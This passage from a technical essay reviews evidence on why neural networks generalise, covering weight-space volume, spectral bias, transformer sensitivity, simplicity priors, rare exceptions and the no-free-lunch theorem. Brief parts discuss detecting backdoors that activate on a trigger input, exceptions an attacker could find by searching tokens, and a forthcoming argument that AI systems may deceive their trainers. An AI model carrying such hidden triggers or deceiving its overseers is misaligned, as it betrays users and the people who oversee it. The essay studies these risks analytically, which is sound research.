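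This reconciliation is plausible, but the evidence for it depends partly on how we measure gradient descent's lead. The typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 MNIST examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. By that measure the lead grew, although it shrank for SGD and on Fashion-MNIST. Data size can't explain the whole disagreement, since one of Yang and colleagues' training sets had only 40 points, hardly more than Peleg and Hein's 32. Networks with two-valued weights also need a special training method, so the comparison with gradient descent may not carry over to ordinary networks.

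Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the test data as well as the network, so the network alone can't determine whether good solutions fill most of the volume. They think good solutions do so when the target is simple, as a consequence of simplicity bias.

### Random solutions are far from generic

The transfer premise depends little on how this dispute is resolved. A function chosen uniformly from all those that fit the 30 training digits would get about 10 percent of the unseen digits right. The chance that it would get at least 28.5 percent of 10,000 right is below 10^−580. With 600 examples, random solutions reach 75.0 percent, and the chance that a uniformly chosen function would do as well is below 10^−5,000.

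Accurate functions are so rare among all possible functions that something has to favour them by at least several hundred orders of magnitude for a network to find one. Random weights already do this before gradient descent begins, so the departure from typical functions doesn't depend on a property of gradient descent that another training method might lack.

However, a network can be far from generic and still perform badly. A network that gets 28.5 percent of digits right gets most of them wrong. These numbers therefore don't weaken an argument for failure that needs only a modest error rate, rather than the error rate of a typical function.

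### The volume around a trained network

These counts all involve small networks. For larger ones, Scherlis and Belrose measure the region around a single network's trained weights in which the network behaves almost the same. They move from the trained weights in a straight line in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by more than a set amount. From many such distances they estimate the region's volume, and then the probability that weights drawn from the starting distribution would land in it.

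For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. The volume hypothesis is about relative volumes, and every specific behaviour of a large model may be this rare, so the low probability alone is not evidence against the hypothesis.

The estimate is also very rough. If the region is shaped like a needle, nearly all random directions leave it almost at once, and sampling misses the few long directions that contain most of the volume. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simplest version of the method gives answers that are too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, but they can't tell how close the improved estimates are to the truth. Converted into a description length, as in the bound on P(f), the figure for Pythia is about 39 bits per weight. This is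 a loose measure of the model's complexity, since storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number would take fewer bits.

Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR10. They added a term to one copy's loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still fit its training data but predicted worse on new images, and by the end of training its region was smaller than the normal network's. The difference appeared even when they measured outputs only on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

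The volume hypothesis predicts this result, but it comes from only one pair of networks. The poisoned network had the larger region for much of the training, until it began to overfit at around 30,000 steps and the order reversed.

### Inputs unlike the training data

These experiments all define a function by its outputs on a limited set of ordinary inputs. Mingard and colleagues count two networks as computing the same function if they agree on 100 test images, even if they disagree on every other image. Pakman and colleagues use 10,000 test images from the same collection as the training images. Scherlis and Belrose compare Pythia's outputs on 20 passages of text similar to its training data.

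A sampler could match gradient descent perfectly on such inputs and differ from it completely on others. The seven-bit experiments avoid this problem only because they cover every input. Nobody has measured these volumes in models the size of today's leading language models, which developers train in several stages with different objectives. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Their measurements on Pythia could reveal a backdoor only if the trigger occurred in the 20 passages, or if the backdoor also made the model more sensitive to changes in its weights on ordinary text.

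## Why networks learn low frequencies first

The experiments on volume compare networks after training. The order in which a network learns parts of its target during training provides separate evidence. Networks usually first fit the parts that vary slowly with the input, and fit the rapidly varying parts much later. Researchers call this the frequency principle, or spectral bias.

### The frequency of a function

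The function sin(2πkx) completes k cycles as x goes from 0 to 1, so its frequency is k. Fourier analysis represents a function as a sum of such waves, each with its own strength. High frequencies allow the output to change a lot when the input changes a little. If k = 50, moving x by 0.01 can take the wave from its peak to its trough, while if k = 1 the same move changes the output by at most 0.063.

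*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of frequency in image classification. Image frequency describes how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next, so a sharp edge has a high image frequency. Response frequency describes how fast the classifier's output changes as the pixel values change. The output can change gradually even when the photographs are full of sharp edges. The frequency principle is about response frequency, which is also the kind that matters for adversarial examples.

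### How fast each part of the error shrinks

The mechanism is clearest in a very wide network. Each weight then moves so little during training that the output depends almost linearly on the weights. Let e_i be the error at training input x_i, meaning the network's output minus the target. With a squared-error loss, gradient flow changes the errors according to

de_i/dt = −Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) e_j.

K(x_i, x_j) measures how much correcting the output at x_j also moves the output at x_i. K is called the neural tangent kernel, and in a very wide network it stays almost constant during training.

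Correcting a network's output at one input usually moves its outputs at neighbouring inputs in the same direction, so errors that neighbours share shrink faster than errors that alternate in sign. Suppose the training inputs form a ring with an even number of points, and correcting one point by 1 also moves each of its two neighbours by 0.4. If every error is +1, each point receives a total correction of 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. If the errors alternate between +1 and −1, the neighbours' corrections oppose each point's own, and it receives only 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. The alternating pattern, which has the highest frequency possible on the ring, therefore shrinks one ninth as fast as the uniform one.

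Any set of errors is a sum of patterns that shrink without changing shape, called the eigenfunctions of K. If pattern k has eigenvalue λ_k, its error at time t is

error_k(t) = error_k(0) × e^(−λ_k t).

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved that training decomposes in this way, with each eigenvalue setting how fast the network learns the corresponding pattern. They also showed that when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, networks more easily learn the lower-degree spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's version of low-frequency waves.

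Small differences in λ matter because λ appears in an exponent. Suppose a slowly varying component has λ = 1 and a rapidly varying one has λ = 0.01. At t = 5, the error in the slowly varying component has fallen to e^(−5), or 0.7 percent of its starting value, while the error in the rapidly varying component is still at e^(−0.05), or 95 percent. The first error reaches 1 percent at t = 4.6 and the second at t = 460.

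Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change as they train, so Xu and colleagues analysed a different simple case, a network with one hidden layer of tanh units and small weights. A tanh unit with a small incoming weight changes gradually with its input. It therefore has only weak high-frequency components, and adjusting it does little to correct a high-frequency error. Xu and colleagues proved that for any two frequencies the network has not yet fitted, the error at the lower one produces the larger gradient for almost all small weight settings. The exceptions take up at most a fraction C e^(−c/δ) of the weight settings within distance δ of zero, for some constants c and C. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this kind of analysis to deeper networks and other units, and relates how fast a network learns each frequency to how smooth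 the network is.

The Jacobi method, a standard step-by-step way to solve differential equations numerically, removes high-frequency errors faster than low-frequency ones, the opposite of what networks do. Xu and colleagues solved an equation both ways and found that the quickest approach was to train a network for a while and then switch to the Jacobi method.

### The first experiments

Two groups discovered the frequency principle independently in 2018. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) trained a network with six layers of 256 ReLU units on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the wave of frequency 50 was ten times as strong as the wave of frequency 5 and fitting it first would have reduced the error most.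 This agrees with the decay formula, in which the fraction of an error that remains depends on λ_k and t but not on the error's initial size.

In a second experiment, they moved the weights of a trained network a small distance in random directions. The high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated much more than the low-frequency parts. Weights that produce high frequencies need precise tuning, so they occupy a small volume of weight space. This links the order of learning to the volumes measured in random networks.

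Direct Fourier analysis of a function with 784 inputs requires too much computation, so both groups needed indirect tests for images. Rahaman and colleagues took MNIST digits from two classes and added a wave to the labels as noise. Low-frequency noise made the network's predictions on new images worse. High-frequency noise barely affected the best score the network reached, because the network learned the true labels before the noise. With further training it fitted the noise as well, and its predictions got worse.

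Xu and colleagues used two methods. One measured frequencies along the direction in image space in which the training images vary most. The other averaged each label with the labels of nearby images to get a low-frequency part, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. They compared each part with the same part of the network's output throughout training. The low-frequency part converged first on MNIST and CIFAR10, for fully connected and convolutional networks, including VGG16, a large image network of the time. This held for more than one loss function, so the effect is not limited to the squared error assumed in the derivation above.

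The same principle explains why a network can fail to learn parity from a sample of inputs. Parity contains only high frequencies, but a random sample of its values can look as if it contains low ones, just as a wheel filmed at too few frames per second can seem to turn slowly. Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. Its output for the full set of inputs differed from parity at almost every frequency, and they argue that this happened because the network first fit the false low frequencies in the sample.

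*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) later found the bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Changes to training that improved accuracy on CIFAR10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples of each class.

### Transformers favour functions that rarely change

Text consists of separate tokens, so we can't change an input by an arbitrarily small amount. Researchers instead ask how often the output changes when one token does. For a function of N bits, the sensitivity of an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the answer. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over different subsets of the bits.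 These parities correspond to waves, and the number of bits in a subset corresponds to frequency. High-frequency functions, which rely on large subsets, have high average sensitivity.

Here are some functions of 101 bits:

| Function | Average sensitivity | Inputs with sensitivity zero |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | None |
| Majority (are there more ones than zeros?) | About 8 | About 84% |
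| A function drawn uniformly at random | About 50 | About one in total |
| Parity | 101 | None |

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) extended the measure to images and text by adding a little random noise to one image patch, or to one token's internal representation, and checking whether the predicted label changed. Trained transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and fully connected networks on image tasks, and than LSTMs on language tasks. The transformers were about equally sensitive to every token, while the LSTMs responded more to recent ones. Adding a term to the training objective that lowered sensitivity further also made transformers more robust to corrupted CIFAR10 images.

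Vasudeva and colleagues tested whether a small attention model prefers rules with low sensitivity or rules that use few tokens, two preferences that are easy to confuse. They used artificial data that the model could classify with either of two rules, one relying on a few rare but decisive tokens and the other on many common ones. The model learned whichever rule was less sensitive, even when that rule used more tokens.

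The theory is weaker than the experiments. The proof is for a simplified form of attention, and it shows that the kernel's eigenvalues do not increase as the number of bits in a parity goes from 0 to 2 to 4, or from 1 to 3 to 5. It does not compare the eigenvalues for even numbers of bits with those for odd numbers, and it allows the eigenvalues within each sequence to be equal.

The way transformers combine tokens may explain the bias. An attention layer computes a weighted average over all N tokens. If the network's weights are bounded, no token's share of the average can exceed a constant divided by N, so changing one token in a long input changes the average very little. Layer normalisation divides each signal by its spread, so it can magnify this change, but it magnifies it a lot only when the spread is very close to zero. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions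 Hard for Transformers?* that a transformer computing a function as sensitive as parity on long inputs must therefore be brittle. Tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its predictions and typically make the function it computes much less sensitive.

This brittleness disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. For parity, it can keep a running answer and update it one bit at a time, so each step depends on only two bits. The limit therefore applies to models that answer immediately, and much less to language models that reason in text first.

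Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, went further by counting the inputs with sensitivity zero. Consider a transformer with L layers of width D. They proved that for almost every setting of its weights, once N is large enough, there are at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of length N for which no single flip changes the answer. Parity has no such inputs, so almost no setting of the weights computes parity at every length. The bias is real and does not merely reflect which functions are most numerous, since a uniformly drawn function has only one such input on average and has none about 37 percent of the time.

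"Large enough" can be very large. For 12 layers of width 768, the bound is about N^27, which exceeds the number of N-bit inputs until N passes 200. The theorem also rules out copying the first bit of sufficiently long inputs, although transformers reliably learn to do this at moderate lengths. In the experiments, trained transformers kept their low sensitivity, learned majority and failed to learn parity.

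This is a sound argument of the kind Yao attempted, in which the exceptions form a null set in weight space. It doesn't conflict with the proof that robustly safe networks have positive volume, because that proof applies only to a bounded set of inputs and this theorem covers inputs of every length. Yao expected networks to be unstable almost everywhere, but these transformers fail in the opposite way, by responding too little to changes in their input.

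### Large pretrained models

Recent studies of large models mostly measure frequencies in the data, so they test a related idea rather than the frequency principle itself. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025) measures how strongly the scores of OpenAI's CLIP respond to coarse and fine detail in an image. This CLIP is a model that matches images with captions and is unrelated to the training method of the same name. In one fine-tuned version, replacing the ReLU units with smoother ones lowered the response to fine detail from 2.06 to 1.33 but barely changed the response to coarse detail (3.28 to 3.22). The smoother models generally did better on images from unfamiliar sources, but less smooth ones were more robust to direct adversarial attacks, so no single measure of simplicity should be treated as a measure of robustness.

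In forecasting models, how well a network captures high frequencies can depend heavily on how it receives its input. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), Yu, Maddix and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, a transformer trained on many kinds of time series. The model groups consecutive values into patches before processing them. On a signal made of one slow and one fast wave, a version with 16 values per patch largely missed the fast wave, while a version with one value per patch captured part of it. The attention scores in the 16-value version mainly followed the low-frequency patches. This bias is a drawback when forecasting chaotic systems, where fast fluctuations carry essential information.

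### What this adds to the case against the transfer premise

The evidence from random weights mostly concerns untrained networks that compute yes/no functions of a few bits. The frequency principle describes how networks learn during training, and it covers continuous inputs and real-valued outputs.

We can pick a typical function by tossing a coin for the output at each unlabelled input. The random part of that function has, on average, as much strength at the highest frequencies as at the lowest. Training a very wide network gives a very different result, because patterns with a very small λ stay close to their values at the random starting weights, and an ordinary ReLU network starts with little strength at high frequencies. The trained network therefore has strong high frequencies mainly when fitting the data requires them and training has lasted long enough to fit them.

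The experiments also partly test Yao's claim that useful tasks are themselves unstable. Xu and colleagues found that the labels of MNIST and CIFAR10 images contain mostly low frequencies in the directions they examined, so a network can fit these labels without learning a rapidly varying function. The test is incomplete because it uses a limited number of images, and the correct answer could vary rapidly between them.

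### The high frequencies that remain

The frequency principle concerns only when a network learns high frequencies. In the decay calculation, the rapidly varying component also reaches 1 percent error if training continues a hundred times as long. The networks that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random labels eventually fitted all or nearly all of those labels. A developer can prevent this by stopping training early, but the network then also misses any real detail at high frequencies.

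The bias also depends on the network's design. In the ring example, it vanishes if correcting one point has no effect on its neighbours, because every pattern then shrinks at the same rate. Encoding nearby inputs so that they differ more has a similar effect. For example, if the target is sin(2π × 50x) and the inputs are sin(2π × 50x) and cos(2π × 50x) instead of x, the network only has to copy one of its inputs. Engineers use encodings like this, known as Fourier features, to help networks learn fine detail. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that replacing ReLU with a hat-shaped unit, which rises and then falls back to zero, also removes the bias. This agrees with the finding in *Neural Redshift* that networks with some units tend to compute complex functions even at random weights.

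A function's frequency along the data can also differ from its frequency across the input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed their training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with a target that oscillated along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned high frequencies along the curve. Because the curve winds back and forth, a function that varies gradually across the plane can change many times along it.

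Training on points from a curve leaves the network unconstrained on the rest of the plane. Two networks with different random starts both classified points on a 20-petal flower almost perfectly, but gave very different answers elsewhere. Image data also leaves some directions unconstrained. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so their input value is always zero. The gradient for a weight attached to such a pixel is the pixel's value times another number, so it is zero too. Unless the training method also shrinks all weights, these weights keep their random starting values. The network's response to a bright corner pixel then depends partly on chance, and low error on real digits gives no information about that response.

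A function can also have very little strength at high frequencies and still change sharply in places. Adding a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 to any smooth function between 0 and 1 has almost no effect on its measured spectrum, because the spike's average squared size over the interval is only about 0.00003. But the spike's sides have a slope of 20,000, so it falls from its peak to zero over a distance of 0.00005. The theory for ReLU networks allows for such uneven behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues showed that with d inputs, the strength of frequency k falls as fast as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but can fall as slowly as 1/k² in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between the network's linear pieces.

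## Whether a simple function can still fail on rare inputs

Ordinary networks compute functions very different from a typical function, but this doesn't make them safe, because a function can have a short description and still give unacceptable answers on a few inputs. How far simplicity protects against such failures depends partly on why simple functions predict well.

### Simple classes and simple functions

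Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that nobody has properly explained this. Classical learning theory measures the simplicity of a whole class of functions by its capacity, roughly the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Enough training examples guarantee that every function in the class has nearly the same error on new inputs from the same source as on the training data, but only if the capacity is finite. This theorem gives a reason to prefer simple classes without assuming that the world is simple.

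The functions in a simple class can be as complicated as you like. For a class of N functions, a standard bound that Mingard and colleagues also use holds with probability 1 − δ for every function that fits all m training examples:

error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m

Suppose we fix 1,000 functions in advance, choosing every output by coin toss. With m = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, we can be 99 percent confident that any of these functions that fits all the examples has an error of at most about 1.2 percent on new inputs. In practice none of them would fit real labels, but the guarantee doesn't depend on their being simple. The functions sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, α, yet as a class they have infinite capacity.

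Recent explanations of deep learning rely instead on the simplicity of the single function that training selects. No known theorem connects this kind of simplicity to good prediction, so Sterkenburg and colleagues think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

The closest thing to such a theorem is a variant of the same bound. Before seeing any data, we give every function a codeword, making sure that no codeword is the beginning of another. If a function's codeword has L bits, we can replace ln N with L ln 2. A function with a 100-bit codeword that fits 10,000 examples then has an error of at most 0.74 percent, again with 99 percent probability. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that related bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible, which is an assumption about the learning problem. We need that assumption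 to explain why a function with a short codeword fitted the data, but if a network turns out to compute such a function, the bound applies without it.

Joar Skalse has worked on simplicity bias in networks. In a discussion of the forum post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse accepts that the link between low Kolmogorov complexity and good prediction is an assumption about the real world that mathematics can't establish.

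Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to defend the assumption. The first is to treat the simplicity of the world as a basic principle of inductive reasoning, as the philosopher E. K. Chen does for the laws of physics. They find this too strong, and point out that a simple world can't explain the success of machine learning if that success is our evidence that the world is simple. The second is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, although this applies less well to text taken in bulk from the internet. The third is to defend the assumption one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that real photographs have special statistical regularities that deep networks exploit well.

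The defences based on data collection and on particular domains are more plausible than the claim about the whole world, but they offer less protection against rare failures. If simple functions work because of how people gathered the data, we have no reason to expect them to work on inputs that nobody would have gathered.

### Simplicity depends on the language

Description length also depends on the language of the description, as it did for parity. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds found until 2020 are green while later ones are blue. The second seems more complicated because it includes a date. In a language with the words "grue" for "green until 2020, then blue" and "bleen" for the reverse, the second hypothesis is just "all emeralds are grue", and the first becomes "all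 emeralds are grue until 2020, then bleen". The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented these words to make this point.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives the standard reply that changing the language shifts K by at most a constant, roughly the length of an interpreter. This constant may matter for exceptions, because a date or a single unusual input can take only ten or twenty bits to specify. If the constant is 100 bits, changing the language could easily make a rule with one exception simpler than the same rule without it.

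The choice of language can matter a lot for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites work by Leike and Hutter showing that any way of acting in any environment can count as optimal for some universal machine, the computer that runs the programs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one minimal reference machine. People could still write in their preferred languages by supplying interpreters, and the hidden constants would stay small.

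Such an agreement would settle how people measure simplicity, but it wouldn't change which functions networks tend to learn. A network's architecture and starting weights determine which functions are simple for it. Skalse says that existing results don't show exactly which measure of complexity describes networks' bias towards simple functions, and guesses that for fully connected networks it is close to the size of the smallest logical circuit. We therefore can't assume that an exception that seems awkward to us is complex for a network.

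### Simple functions and simple programs

K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, not the length of the program that a particular network uses. The seven-bit network with about 2,000 weights takes about 64,000 bits to store at 32 bits per weight, even when it computes "always answer 0". So evidence that a network computes a simple function doesn't show that its internal calculation is simple or easy to understand.

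A short program can also fail on an enormous number of scattered inputs. A hash function is a short, fixed procedure that turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. A system that answers correctly unless the hash of its input begins with 20 zeros will fail on about one input in a million, with no visible pattern. Describing this failure rule takes perhaps a few thousand bits, however long the inputs are. Listing one arbitrary input of 10,000 bits would take more, so failing on a vast number of inputs can add less to K than failing on just one.

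An ordinary network is unlikely to learn the hash rule by accident, because flipping any bit of the input changes the hash completely, and networks tend not to learn functions this sensitive. But the example shows that low Kolmogorov complexity alone doesn't rule out scattered failures. Any protection against them has to come from more specific biases, such as the bias toward low frequencies.

### What an exception costs

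Suppose a rule takes K bits to describe, and a network has learned the rule with one exception. If the exception could be in any of 2^k places, locating it takes about k bits, so the network's function takes about K + k bits to describe.

Under a prior with exponent a = 1, each extra bit halves a function's probability, so each one-exception function is about 2^−k times as likely as the rule. But there are 2^k of these functions. Their total probability is

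2^k × 2^−(K+k) = 2^−K,

which is the same as the probability of the rule itself. The prior makes each particular exception unlikely but hardly reduces the chance of having an exception somewhere.

The table shows this calculation for a rule on seven-bit inputs. The last three columns give the total probability of all functions with a given number of exceptions, divided by the probability of the rule without exceptions.

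| Exceptions | Number of functions | Bits to locate them | Total if a = 1 | Total if a = 0.9 | Total if a = 0 (uniform draw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 128 | 7 | 1 | 1.6 | 128 |
| 2 | 8,128 | 13.0 | 1 | 2.5 | 8,128 |
| 3 | 341,376 | 18.4 | 1 | 3.6 | 341,376 |

The bias greatly reduces the number of exceptions we should expect compared with a uniform draw, but it doesn't make zero exceptions much more likely than one or two. The same cancellation makes every level of complexity about equally likely when a = 1, as Mingard and colleagues observed in their ordered tanh network.

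The table leaves out the bits needed to state how many exceptions there are. The number of bits needed grows slowly with the number of exceptions. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* gives an upper bound of about log₂ j + 2 log₂ log₂ j bits, plus a constant, for describing a number j. For ten exceptions, that is about 7 bits plus the constant. Large numbers of exceptions are therefore somewhat less likely than the table suggests.

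*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) proves a result of this kind for sequences. If a pattern has held for n − 1 steps, Solomonoff's prior gives a break at step n a probability of at most about 2^−K(n), multiplied by a factor that depends on the pattern. For most n, this bound is less than 1/n. The bound is looser when n has a short description, so a break at step 1,000,000 may be more likely than one at step 837,462.

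For inputs of 1,000 bits, the probability of an exception at one input chosen in advance is about 2^−1000 times the rule's probability, but the probability of an exception somewhere is comparable to that of none. A single exception like this would be nearly harmless, because neither an ordinary user nor an attacker guessing at random would ever find it.

Exceptions that cover many inputs are more worrying, and they can take fewer bits to describe. Suppose a language model follows a rule unless its input contains one particular token from a vocabulary of 50,000. Specifying the token takes about 15.6 bits, whatever the length of the input. There are 50,000 such functions, so the same cancellation applies. But an attacker could find this exception by trying every token.

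This accounting assumes that a function's probability depends only on its description length. Real networks have other biases, and a function with an isolated exception, where flipping any single bit of the input changes the answer, may be much less likely than its length suggests.

### A case where the probabilities are exact

A perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted total of its input bits is above zero. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied perceptrons with random weights and no threshold term, meaning no constant added to the total. They proved that if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of its size and of the other signs, the number t of inputs on which the perceptron outputs 1 has the distribution

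P(t) = 2^−n for t = 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and considers every way to choose their signs. Each choice gives a different value of t. With two inputs and weights of size 1 and 2, for example:

| Weights | Inputs with output 1 | t |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | None | 0 |
| 1, −2 | 10 | 1 |
| −1, 2 | 01, 11 | 2 |
| 1, 2 | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

All four choices of sign are equally likely, so each value of t has probability 1/4. The value t = 4 is impossible because the input 00 always gives a total of zero.

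With seven inputs, every t from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the constant function "always 0" has t = 0, so it has probability 1/128. A perceptron can compute seven functions with t = 1, each with its exception at an input containing a single 1. To get one of them, the corresponding weight must be positive, the other six negative, and the positive one the smallest in size. If the weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, this has probability 1/128 × 1/7, or 1/896. The seven one-exception functions therefore have a total probability of 1/128, the same as the constant function.

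A function drawn uniformly from all functions has about a 4 × 10^−37 chance of outputting 1 on exactly one input. The perceptron makes this outcome vastly more likely, but having no exceptions is no more likely than having one.

The theorem depends on details of the perceptron. If the bits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, opposite inputs always get opposite answers, so t is always half the number of inputs. Mingard and colleagues found that a large random threshold term makes the constant functions far more likely, with "always 0" and "always 1" each approaching a probability of one half. Adding many ReLU layers has a similar effect. These networks suppress exceptions to a constant rule, but we can't infer from this how they treat exceptions to other rules. The perceptron therefore illustrates the accounting, but the theorem doesn't apply to trained language models.

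### Which exceptions the data remove

Correct training labels rule out exceptions at the training inputs. Suppose a rule starts out as probable as its 128 one-exception versions combined, as in the a = 1 column. If 64 labelled inputs all agree with the rule, they eliminate half of those versions, so the rule is twice as likely as the remaining versions combined. After 127 such labels, only one version remains, and the rule is 128 times as likely.

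Labelled data rules out functions with many exceptions much faster. If a function has ten exceptions in random places, the chance that none of them is among the 64 labelled inputs is about 1 in 1,500. This is why a modest amount of data can give good average accuracy when the prior favours simple rules.

In larger input spaces, whether training removes an exception depends on how often it comes up in the training data. If each training example has probability p of revealing it, the probability that none of m examples does is (1 − p)^m. After a million examples, that probability is about 1 in 22,000 when p is 1 in 100,000, and about 90 percent when p is 1 in 10 million. If the inputs that trigger the exception never occur in the training data, p is zero and no amount of similar data will remove it.

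*Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) shows that if all ravens are black, an ideal learner using Solomonoff induction assigns this law a probability that tends to 1 as observations accumulate, because every possible date for the first exception eventually passes. But a network's training data can grow without ever including some kinds of input, just as observing emeralds before 2020 can't establish whether they are green or grue.

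A few wrong labels in the training data can also create exceptions, because a network that fits them has to depart from the correct rule at those inputs. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin in which the learned function is the sum of a simple part that makes the predictions and a "spiky" part that fits the noise. The function gives wrong answers at the spikes, but these can be narrow enough to have almost no effect on average accuracy.

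### Accuracy and consistency in current models

Current language models have high average accuracy but occasionally fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple rule for editing text. The tasks form 136 families, each with four versions that require the same skill. Each model tried every task six times, and the researchers estimated the chance that a model would succeed on all 16 tries if it tried each of a family's four versions four times.

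| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 tries in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times. If GPT-6.2 Astra had failed independently on 2.2 percent of tries, it would have got all 16 right only about 70 percent of the time. It did better because its errors were concentrated on particular tasks, which it usually got wrong on every attempt. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model never solved and half from tasks it solved only sometimes.

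When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four versions and solved the other three on all six tries. This was true of 61 to 85 percent of such families, depending on the model. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. That version accounted for 78 failed tries, and the other three for 11 in total. If failures occurred in random places, they would rarely coincide like this across models from different companies, so something about these tasks, or about what the models have in common, must make the tasks harder.

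These results are consistent with a mostly correct rule that has a few exceptions, but Kelly and colleagues didn't measure the simplicity of what the models had learned. They also chose tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than for everyday questions. People also made mistakes, answering 90.8 percent correctly on the original version of each task, and nobody tested whether they would succeed 16 times.

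About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects that partly hide one another. In another 8 percent, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a familiar puzzle even though the researchers had changed a crucial detail. The altered puzzles contained the exception, but the model still applied the usual rule.

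## Arguments that count functions or goals

The calculations about exceptions counted functions and weighted each one by its probability. Several well-known arguments use only counts, including an argument that no learning method is better than any other and an argument that advanced AI systems will probably deceive the people who train them.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed in the 1990s, every learning method has the same average accuracy on unseen inputs if all targets are equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls and 2^8 = 256 ways to label them "tasty" or "not tasty". Suppose we have tried six of the bowls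 and liked none of them. Four of the 256 labellings still fit:

| Correct labels of the other two bowls | Error if we predict "not tasty" twice | Error if we predict "tasty" twice |
|---|---|---|
| Not tasty, not tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Not tasty, tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Tasty, not tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Tasty, tasty | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Predicting one of each also gives an average error of 50 percent. The same is true for any other labels on the first six bowls, so every method averages 50 percent error over all 256 targets.

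The seven-bit example fixed the target and drew the learner's function at random, whereas here the target is random and the learner can use any algorithm. In both cases, each prediction on an unseen input has a one-half chance of being correct.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. By his reasoning, cross-validation, which tests several methods on data held back from training and picks the best, has no more formal justification than picking the method that does worst.

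The conclusion depends on how likely each target is. If P(f) is now the probability that f is the target, and A(f) is the learner's accuracy when it is, then

average accuracy = Σ P(f) A(f), summed over all targets f.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) likewise describes performance as an inner product of two vectors with one entry per target. A learner does well if it is accurate on the likely targets. In the oatmeal example, suppose we give "never tasty" a tenth of the probability and spread the rest evenly over all 256 labellings. After six bad bowls, the expected error is about 6 percent for predicting that the next two will be bad and 94 percent for predicting that both will be tasty.

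Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that a uniform distribution over targets already assumes that learning is impossible, because it makes the next label fifty-fifty whatever came before. Wolpert replied that the true distribution could favour a bad method as easily as a good one, and that all methods again perform equally when averaged over all possible distributions. But that average is also uniform, so it needs a justification too.

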